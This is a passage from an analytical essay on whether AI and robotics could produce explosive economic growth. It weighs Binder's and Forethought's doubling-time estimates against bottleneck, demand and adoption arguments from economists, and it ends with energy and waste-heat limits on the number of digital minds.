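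These figures make the headline estimate of a yearly doubling look optimistic. Binder intends the third row of his results, where mining is twice as costly, to cover the switch to renewable energy as well. But the growth rate in that row is 70 percent, far above his figures for solar and nuclear power. If construction delays reduce the solar growth rate by the same proportion as the 70 percent rate, growth is about 38 percent and a doubling takes 22 months, even if people consume nothing beyond what production needs. In August, Binder wrote that an economy without fossil fuels would have doubling times closer to two years than one. A reader also pointed out that four hours of storage isn't enough to get through a night. Binder agreed and added that the batteries can be expensive.

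### The slow first years

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. In the two-sector example, suppose 100 of the 110 machines are in factories and 10 are in power stations. The power stations can then supply energy for 33 new machines a year instead of 100. Growth starts at 20 percent a year, and it stays below 81 percent until enough new machines have gone into power stations.

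The United States has a similar problem, since it makes many consumer goods and services but little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simplified version with 71 industries to look for the fastest route from the present economy to the best mix, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. The fastest plan is nearly always to build up machinery and metals first and switch near the end to whatever goods people want more of. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it isn't on the direct line.

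Machinery and metal production could double within months. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Binder uses it as his measure of the economy's size.

| | Electricity doubles after | Doubles again after another |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Wartime hours, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
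| Wartime hours, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

If people invested only 30 percent of output and construction delays averaged a year, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Investing more than about 70 percent hardly helps, since the machinery industry can't use the money faster. Tearing down unneeded shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most.

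A small start delays the process only a little. Binder also considered a simpler case in which investors put part of national output into a separate, fully automatic set of factories. If they invest 13 percent every year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automatic sector doubles about once a year, and seven doublings multiply it by 128. A country that invested little in automation would therefore see the same growth a few years later, provided that the automatic sector could keep all its output.

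During the build-up, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise as investors outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while. The first two or three years of an industrial explosion would therefore bring a boom in machine tools and little change in the supply of most other things.

### Methods suited to robots

Today's factories suit a world where workers are expensive and equipment can pay for itself slowly. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it chose afresh among the production methods people already know.

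The change he is most confident about is to stop building things that only human staff need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs. That raises growth from about 68 percent a year to 88 percent, which shortens the doubling time from twelve months to nine. A second change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years is a negligible part of the total for nearly all that time, so most of the work of making it durable is wasted.

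Old methods could also come back. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, the old mill is the better choice. With robots doing all the work, American industry as it was in 1947 could have multiplied more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Binder assumes the automated economy can use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 for each of 97 comparable goods. With all the changes combined, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

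The lower end of that range is less certain because it relies on estimates of how flimsy each kind of equipment can be. He got these estimates from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them. He calls them rough but thinks the total is more reliable than the individual figures.

An engineer commenting on the post argued that Binder had missed the largest gain, which would come from making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times as fast in a machine one fifth the size. The engineer had once calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop, which could later build full-sized machines. But ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on heat flow don't speed up in this way. Since an economy needs all its parts, these would eventually limit how fast it could grow.

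### How fast energy could reproduce

Any power source must generate as much energy as went into building it before it yields a surplus. If a solar panel takes ten days to do so, an economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than 10 percent a day, however good its other machines are. The fourth part of the series estimates that, with present solar technology, the whole electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to build it, which limits growth to 64 percent a year.

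Binder then sketches a power system designed only to multiply quickly. Its panels are plastic films about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The panels last one year instead of twenty-five. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. Including storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, it could double every 16 days at best. Across his other designs, with allowances for transport, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

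Parts of this design don't yet work as well as they would need to. The panels use layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers have not yet deployed at scale in this form. The battery's catalyst would need to last a full year, but researchers have run it only for hundreds of hours. The lorries that deliver the parts would have to do the same work as today's with about one-nineteenth of the energy.

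Even if all of it worked, the 16 days would apply only to energy. Binder finds that if energy cost nothing in an economy using present technology, maximum growth would rise only from 115 to about 150 percent a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. For the whole economy to double in weeks, somebody would have to redesign those industries as thoroughly as he redesigned solar power. He thinks mining and smelting could keep up but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

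### Forethought's three stages

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated a similar starting speed using a rougher method. Its 2025 article, which the group calls a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A single rise in output of about tenfold | Differences in productivity between workers and between firms |
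| Robots run the factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Output of US factories relative to their equipment, and what a robot could earn |
| Machines build at very small scales | Doubling in days or weeks | Breeding rates of fruit flies and rats |

In the first stage, AI watches workers through cameras and tells each of them what to do next. Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs, then rounds the result to about tenfold. This is probably far too high. The best firms are partly the ones with the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines. The evidence Binder uses for the same question suggests a much smaller gain from better management. The best tenth of American plants get at least 50 percent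 more from their inputs than the average plant, and only about a third of such differences comes from management, research, computers and education. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by 10 to 15 percent.

The estimate for the second stage has better support. In 2022, the value that American factories added was worth about 48 percent of their physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they had. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because AI could run the machines better. As a cross-check, it considers a $100,000 robot that does the work of six ordinary labourers and earns back its price in five months. New robots also need new factories, which would be very expensive to build in weeks, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about one year because AI engineers would be cheap.

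Forethought also notes that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those industries were small parts of a much larger economy that supplied them with steel, power and workers, so they show how fast one product can grow when its inputs are available. Expanding the supply of those inputs as well is harder. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

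Growth would accelerate as robots got cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, then each of the next three takes six months, and so on. The doubling time would shrink to zero after six years. Some limit must stop this acceleration, and Forethought's own calculation shows that the trend is unreliable when extended too far. By the time robots use a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their number would double every few days on its cautious assumption and in less than a second on its boldest one. Forethought uses living things to estimate an upper limit on the speed of growth.

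### What fast-breeding organisms prove

Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit fly populations can double in days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, which would multiply them 400-fold in a year. Forethought gives more weight to flies and rats than to bacteria because they have brains and can do fairly complicated things.

These animals show that no law of physics requires a complex machine, with sensors, motors and a control system, to take a year to reproduce. Plants are a better example for energy. In the comments on Forethought's article, one reader suggested that growth could be limited by the time solar panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two, so the long delay is due to current panels rather than sunlight.

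The comparison is much weaker evidence about engineering. A laboratory fly eats sugar and protein made by other organisms, while an industry has to start with rock, air and sunlight. Flies and duckweed are mostly water and carbon compounds, which form at low temperatures. No organism smelts steel or grows the silicon crystals used to make chips. An animal also produces only its own kind, whereas a self-replicating industry has to be able to make every machine in the economy. Forethought suggests that tiny replicators could stop copying themselves and start building larger machines, perhaps on instructions from an AI, but nobody has yet designed a replicator that could do this.

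Binder makes a similar point about the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours. They can't generate electricity, support large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Very small artificial machines might do these things, but they would then need batteries and cables made of ordinary matter, which would bring their doubling time back up to weeks. He cannot rule out doubling in several days for machines that use all their energy where they collect it. For an economy like today's, with cities and data centres that draw power from far away, his estimate of weeks is a better guide to the limit than the breeding rate of a fly.

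### Robots and chips in late 2026

No set of machines can yet reproduce itself without people, and the most visible reason is the limited ability of robots. In August 2026, Binder described robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can control robot arms and drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. More capable humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers make few of them and many of their parts are custom-made.

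Binder argues that machines lack the control needed for skilled physical work, not the hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them, so a machine can do skilled work when a competent mind controls it. But those machines were expensive and worked in places where no person could, so slowness and frequent repairs didn't matter much. They don't show that a $30,000 robot could work around the clock for years, which the fast doubling times require.

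There are also still few robots to start from. In May 2025, Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made. In the version of Binder's model with wartime hours, the number passes 20 million about four years after full automation begins, which takes between seven and eight doublings from 100,000. Binder compares his result with a 2025 Epoch AI study, which found that established kinds of robot could double in number every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, reaching 20 million would take six to ten years. To match Binder's four years, the first few doublings would have to be faster, as they often are for a new product. Epoch AI also considered production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand suddenly surged.

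A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the input-output tables show only what would happen if robots could do the work of every miner, welder and electrician, not when or whether they will be able to.

Chips may be harder to multiply than robots. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, software improvements have the shortest delays and chip production probably has the longest. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, even in a factory that is already running. The computing power that companies sell each quarter already doubles about every nine months, faster than Binder's automated economy, but this is partly due to better chip designs. AI chips also depend on a much larger economy for their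 materials, equipment and engineers.

In the comments on the first part of the series, one reader expected the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to a yearly doubling. Binder answered that these chips are too small a share of the equipment an automated economy needs to be the main obstacle, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by expanding more. He conceded that he had not investigated the matter in detail and that his tables might hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry. The reader replied that everything depends on whether more money can speed up such a complicated industry, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling if not at the first.

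The reader's doubt seems justified. Because chips are a small share of costs, the economy could afford to pay far more for them, but manufacturers still might not be able to build the factories in time. Another commenter suggested that the main difficulty may be extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, and that manufacturers could expand production of older kinds of chip much more easily. An economy using older chips would need more chips and more electricity for each mind.

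## Why output might rise slowly even if minds multiply

A shortage of advanced chips is one bottleneck, and economists who expect slow growth think there will be many others. They can think so without doubting the technology. Moll and Imas, for example, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun and expect it to continue. Yet their baseline is economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year over 10 to 15 years, and they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in that period.

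One recommended way to forecast growth is to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. At 16.6 percent for 30 years, people would be a hundred times as rich. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling on schedule takes 6.1 percent in each of the other ten. A forecast of double-digit growth is therefore a large claim, though it could be true. Someone who thinks automated factories could double every year has a reason to expect fast growth.

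For double-digit growth to happen in practice and not only in a textbook model, Moll and Imas argue, five things must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of moving their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
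5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The last condition seems too strict, because some of the models that yield explosive growth hold technology fixed. The fourth matters only if the damage keeps growing, since an attack that permanently removed 5 percent of output would cancel only about four months of growth at 15 percent a year. The argument depends mostly on the other three.

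### A ceiling set by the remaining human tasks

Suppose machines take over most tasks and people keep the rest. Let M be the amount of work done in the automated tasks and H the amount in the human ones, both equal to 1 at the start. If the human tasks have weight h, output is

Y = [(1 − h) M^((σ−1)/σ) + h H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of tasks. If σ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as M grows, and output approaches a ceiling:

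Y_max = H × h^(−σ/(1−σ))

If people keep 5 percent of tasks and H stays at 1, unlimited machine labour raises output at most 20-fold when σ is 0.5, and only 2.7-fold when σ is 0.25. In the second case, a tenfold increase in machine labour brings output within 1 percent of the ceiling, so adding more minds after that would add almost nothing to output.

Human input would rise, however, because the people whose jobs machines took could move to the remaining tasks. If one worker in 20 did those tasks before and the other 19 join them, H rises to 20 and the ceiling rises 20-fold. The table shows how high output could go, as a multiple of its starting level.

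| Share of tasks that stay human | σ = 0.5, human input fixed | σ = 0.5, freed workers move in | σ = 0.25, human input fixed | σ = 0.25, freed workers move in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 2.7 | 54 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 460 |

Binder replies to the bottleneck argument that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then somebody will probably have automated the last tasks. His figure is cautious because it is the limit when σ is zero, meaning that no amount of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another.

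The reply depends on the freed workers being able to do the remaining work. If the last human tasks were surgery and court judgments, few former drivers could take them up soon. If only a quarter of the freed workers could ever do so, the ceilings with 5 percent of tasks left to people would fall from 400 and 54 times the starting output to 115 and 16 times, which is still a great deal of growth. With σ at 0.25 and everyone able to change jobs, people would have to keep about 60 percent of tasks to limit output to a doubling. Bottlenecks can therefore produce Moll and Imas's baseline only if a large part of all work stays human for 15 years, or if people can't change jobs easily.

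The most detailed attempt to measure such bottlenecks is *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). In its model, machines or people can do any task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, productivity would have grown essentially not at all by 2023. Automation helps mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They estimated the gap between these rates of improvement at 5 percentage points a year or more in their January draft, and lowered it to at least 3 in March.

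In the model's projections, growth speeds up, but output is only 19 percent above its old trend by 2060. The first 75 years look very similar whether machines eventually do every task and output becomes infinite, or people keep a few tasks forever. In this model, then, growth is slow because automation spreads slowly.

The model's main weakness as a guide to a world of cheap minds is that its pace of automation comes from history. When automation is gradual, a firm switches to machines just when they cost the same as people, so it gains nothing from the switch itself. If a mind costing $0.96 an hour could suddenly replace a worker paid $30, the gain would be large and immediate. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks industries had already automated, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change.

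*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how fast AI takes over work, and a production function can't determine that speed.

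Shorter-term forecasts vary for the same reason. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but with different inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7.

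The value of σ matters just as much. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That model sets σ at 1, where there is no ceiling, and the article acknowledges that bottlenecks would make the growth trail off. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. But once firms can shift tasks from people to machines, substitution between capital and labour differs from substitution between tasks, so we can't use that estimate to determine which column of the table applies.

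### Cost disease and the human nanny

As machines make most things cheaper, work that still takes human time becomes relatively more expensive, which economists call cost disease. In the formula, if 5 percent of tasks are human, σ is 0.5 and H is fixed, then by the time output has risen tenfold, pay for the human tasks has risen 100-fold and makes up half of all income.

Such a price would make almost any mechanical substitute worth trying, and Restrepo builds his argument on this incentive. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. If AI can do such a job with a finite amount of computing, the price of leaving it to people alone eventually exceeds the cost of that computing, and AI starts doing it too. Only jobs the economy can grow without can stay wholly human, perhaps in hospitality, literature or crafts. Restrepo's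 result assumes that AI can do every job with some finite amount of computing and that computing grows without limit. It gives no date, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that stops in 2041.

Minds that could do any job would add more to output than computers did by making arithmetic abundant. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that when a population doubles and capital has had time to adjust, output at least doubles, because there is more of every kind of work. Binder accepts that services provided by humans will become expensive, but points out that expensive babysitters and singers don't stop factories from building more factories.

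People may also want a human even when a machine could do the job. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that the economy's future lies partly in a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of its value. As basic needs become cheap to satisfy, a growing share of spending would go to this sector, and workers would follow, as 40 percent of the American workforce once left the farms.

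Shulman tested this idea on a claim he thought came from Tim Berners-Lee, that nobody would ever want a robot nanny. He imagined a mature machine that never gets tired or loses its temper, draws on experience with millions of children, can give excellent medical care and is available around the clock. Buying an hour of time from someone on a similar income takes about an hour's wages. Human care around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so it would cost more than four full-time workers' pay. Few parents would pay that for care they could see was worse. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents would refuse a sick child a far better machine doctor just because it lacked the human touch.

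These replies are convincing where people care about the result, as with a child's health. They are less convincing where people want a human to do the work, as with a concert or a handmade table, because improving a machine doesn't make its work human. The hour-for-hour arithmetic also doesn't apply to someone who lives on dividends. Rich owners of machines could bid up the price of a fixed number of human hours until most of their spending went to those hours. That would hold down measured growth but wouldn't stop anyone from building robots.

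### Who buys the output

Wages pay for much of what people buy, so automation could remove customers as well as workers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works this out for an economy with an output of 100. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 percent of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 percent. Another 38 units of spending don't depend on income. Total spending is then

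38 + (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 100 = 100

so everything finds a buyer. Now AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want of the goods on sale. Out of each extra dollar of income, only 23.5 cents now returns as spending, and output settles at 40/0.765, or about 52. The economy could produce far more than before and produces about half as much.

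This example leaves out investment. If owners put their savings into new machines, the money goes to the people who build them, and spending need not fall. Imas calculates that investment would have to exceed half of output, and calls this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Binder calls reinvesting only half of output "arguably conservative", since countries and companies would compete to expand. Binder assumes that robots can build more robots, so profitable projects don't run out for many doublings. Imas assumes that investors build factories to serve consumers, and stop building when consumers stop buying more.

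Imas concludes that output probably won't shrink, because people keep inventing new wants and governments could give everyone a share in a national investment fund. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the low end of forecasts. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could absorb over three doublings if the people who want these goods could pay for them. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues that too few economic studies of AI consider what the extra productivity will be for.

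### Slow adoption and slow experiments

Inventors had working electric dynamos in the 1870s, yet American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around them. Factories needed new layouts and workers needed new skills before the machines raised output. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* treats this as the classic case of a powerful technology that shows up late in the statistics, and computers repeated the pattern.

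How much a delay matters depends on whether the gain is a single step or keeps compounding. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of a single step. It raised productivity growth while people were installing it, and the effect faded once everyone had one. If AI offered a one-time tripling of output, growth would be 11.6 percent a year if the gain were spread over ten years, and 2.2 percent if it were spread over fifty. In that case, slow adoption would prevent explosive growth. If machines can build more machines, a delay only postpones the same growth.

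Binder takes the second view, arguing that a few years of adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects such AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and notes that businesses and consumers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. Binder's case is stronger for new companies, which could use digital minds from the start and wouldn't have to reorganise. In hospitals, courts and power networks, digital minds would first need someone else's permission to work, which skilled immigrants often wait years to get.

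Research also takes time that thinking can't shorten. If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast minds still need five years to finish it. More minds can run more trials side by side and choose better ones, but a trial that must follow patients for five years still takes five years. Jones and Tonetti apply the same weak-link formula to research as to goods. More intelligence barely helps with some problems: Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might forecast local storms only a week or so further ahead. Shulman and Binder reply that copying existing factories doesn't require discoveries. This answers the objection for growth by duplication, but not for forecasts in which new technology makes each doubling faster than the last.

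### The evidence up to 2026

AI has so far had small effects on the economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. It finds small and mixed effects on employment, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The clearest effects are on investment and prices. Spending on data centres has risen sharply, and memory chip and software prices have risen enough to raise headline inflation.

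The Economic Innovation Group also thinks the timing is evidence against AI alone having started the acceleration in productivity, which began when AI investment was still small. It considers a rise in yearly productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. If the higher rate lasted 15 years, each hour of work would produce 11 percent more than if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent. That gain would be large by ordinary standards but far from an explosion.

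AI is widely used, but only for a small part of the working week. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives, and Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises the results. About 70 percent of firms used AI, and three quarters of the executives used it themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Even if AI doubled what they did in that time, they would get less than 4 percent more done in a 40-hour week. They reported little effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years, but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found similarly limited use in another survey, and found that executives perceive larger gains than their firms' figures show.

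Official figures may miss some of the benefit. Firms that adopt AI spend money on training and new procedures, and statisticians don't record most of this as investment. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* explains, measured productivity then dips at first and rises later, when the unrecorded investment starts to raise output. But GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), because it includes the huge spending on data centres before they have made anyone more productive.

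We can't infer much from this about what happens when minds can do all the work. In the table of ceilings, if σ is 0.5 and human input stays fixed, automating half of all tasks could at most double output, while automating 95 percent could raise it at most 20-fold and 99 percent at most 100-fold. Most of the growth comes with the last tasks, so Binder and his critics should both expect modest figures today. The data are evidence against the prediction that chatbots alone would bring a boom by now, but they can't confirm that a boom will come later.

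Evidence from single occupations would be more useful. In an occupation where AI already does nearly everything, if the remaining human work is a true bottleneck, it should become much more valuable, and further automation should stop raising output. If output instead kept rising and the last workers' pay fell, either σ would be higher or the last tasks would be easier to automate than the sceptics think.

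For now, forecasters rely on judgement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Asked to suppose very rapid AI progress, the experts expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 and a fall in labour force participation to 55 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In that scenario, AI surpasses people at many tasks but not all. The table shows how much that difference matters. Some of the economists told the Forecasting Research Institute that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is true, but none of those economies could manufacture workers, so their history may be a poor guide to one that can.

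AI experts and skilled forecasters outside the field disagree about how likely very fast growth is, and debate has not brought them closer. In a 2022 tournament that Asterisk describes, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the median forecaster gave 5 percent. After the two groups read each other's reasons, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the forecasters' had fallen to 2.5. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to state the other side's case to its satisfaction, and their forecasts still didn't converge.

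### Physical output and GDP

Binder declines to convert his physical output figures into GDP because prices would change too much, whereas Moll and Imas forecast GDP. The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services. The quantity of goods doubles every year, the quantity of services never changes, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5.

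| Year | Quantity of goods | Real GDP | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

After ten years people have a thousand times as many goods, but GDP has only doubled, because each good has become so cheap that making more adds little to GDP. If goods had been a tenth of spending at the start, GDP could never have risen by more than 11 percent.

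This example treats everything the machines make as consumer goods. GDP also includes investment, so slow measured growth is much harder to reconcile with an industrial explosion. If new machines stayed at 30 percent of spending and the number built doubled every year, this alone would add more than 20 percentage points to annual growth. Binder's economy reinvests half its output or more. Growth like that would probably show up in official figures, unless machines became so cheap that even a vast building programme took only a small share of spending.

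Experience can settle disputes about how many tasks stay human, how well other work can replace them, how fast firms adopt AI and how much its owners reinvest. People could still disagree about whether a thousandfold rise in goods with a doubling of GDP is an "explosion", because that depends on which they choose to measure. GDP is usually the better guide to how much richer people feel, but the number of minds depends on how many chips, robots and power stations exist.

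The growth bet between Moll and his opponents is about GDP alone. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill and two others, so Moll and Ho gain on average if the chance of a year of 15 percent growth by the end of 2033 is below one in five. The bet measures GDP per human, even if statisticians someday count AI systems as part of the population. Moll would win if human bottlenecks kept American growth at 10 percent, even if most of the world's minds were digital by the deadline.

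## Where growth would stop and which minds would prevail

Whatever happens to GDP, the number of computers and power stations can't keep doubling forever. As energy, land and metals run short, each new mind costs more to supply, so the copying rate b falls until it equals the loss rate d. The simplest equation for this is the logistic curve:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of minds, r is their growth rate per mind when resources are plentiful, and K is the largest number of minds that the resources can keep running. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate per mind falls to half of r when N is half of K, and to zero when N reaches K, where new minds only replace those that drop out.

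Suppose the number of minds is at 1 percent of the ceiling and doubling every year. Exponential growth would reach the ceiling in 6.6 years. Logistic growth would reach only half the ceiling in that time, and would take another 6.6 years to reach 99 percent. Logistic growth slows noticeably only in the last few doublings, so the rough number of doublings left below a ceiling is a fair guide to how soon the ceiling would matter.

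### Sunlight and heat

Shulman's estimate for 80,000 Hours starts from the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 or 10 percent of it would give every person now alive at least a million watts, about 400 times present use. If engineers could match the brain's efficiency, 20 watts would run one brain-equivalent, meaning as much computing as a human brain does. A million watts would then run 50,000 brain-equivalents for each person, or 10,000 robots using 100 watts each, as a human body does. At $100 an hour, 50,000 brain-equivalents would now cost about $44 billion a year per person, although so large a supply of labor would push the wage below $100.

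For eight billion people the budget comes to 8 × 10^15 watts. Plants capture only about 10^14 watts, which Shulman attributes to shortages of nutrients and water. Most sunlight falls on the oceans, where nutrients sink out of reach and plants can't pump them back up. Solar panels don't need nutrients. Panels that turned a fifth of the incoming sunlight into electricity would have to cover 23 percent of the Earth's surface to supply that budget, an area equal to four fifths of all its land.

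Heat may set a tighter limit than space for panels. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the planet can shed more heat only by getting warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming by balancing the heat that arrives against the heat that the surface radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

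T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 degrees above absolute zero, and ΔT is the rise. Q is the added heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre). Human energy use now adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added trap nearly seventy times as much heat.

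Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power because a solar panel adds only the sunlight that would otherwise have gone back into space, while a nuclear plant adds all its heat. Balbi and Lingam find that solar power can cause as little as 30 percent of the heating that nuclear power does, assuming perfect panels. The table applies their equation to Shulman's budget and includes less efficient equipment.

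| Source of 8 × 10^15 watts of electricity | Added heat per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solar panels | 4.7 watts | 1.4 °C |
| Panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity | 24 watts | 6.9 °C |
| Nuclear plants that waste no heat | 16 watts | 4.6 °C |
| Nuclear plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity | 47 watts | 13 °C |

The solar figures assume that the panels replace surfaces as bright as the planet's average. Panels on dark ocean would add less heat.

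Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C causes a global collapse of biodiversity. Other work suggests that warming of 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. With warming of around 42 °C, the planet could lose much of its water. Shulman's budget is therefore close to the limit of what the Earth could withstand, and the choice of power source matters a great deal. Mirrors in space could block sunlight to allow for more machine heat, but the world would be darker.

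Much of the computing could also be done off the Earth. Shulman notes that minds producing designs or research can work in orbit and send back the results, and that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as the Earth does. He multiplies the Earth's budget by up to a billion, which gives 50 trillion brain-equivalents per person and would use about 2 percent of the Sun's output.

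The next table counts doublings from today's energy use of 2 × 10^13 watts. A one-year doubling time is roughly what Forethought and Binder estimate for a fully automated economy. The last column uses growth of 2.3 percent a year, as in a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy.

| Ceiling | Watts | Minds at 20 watts each | Doublings from today | Years if energy use doubles yearly | Years at 2.3 percent growth |
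|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's budget for the Earth | 8 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^14 | 8.6 | 9 | 260 |
| Nuclear heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 9 | 9 | 270 |
| Nuclear heat warms the Earth by 42 °C | 9 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 12 | 12 | 370 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 10^16 | 13 | 13 | 400 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 44 | 44 | 1,350 |

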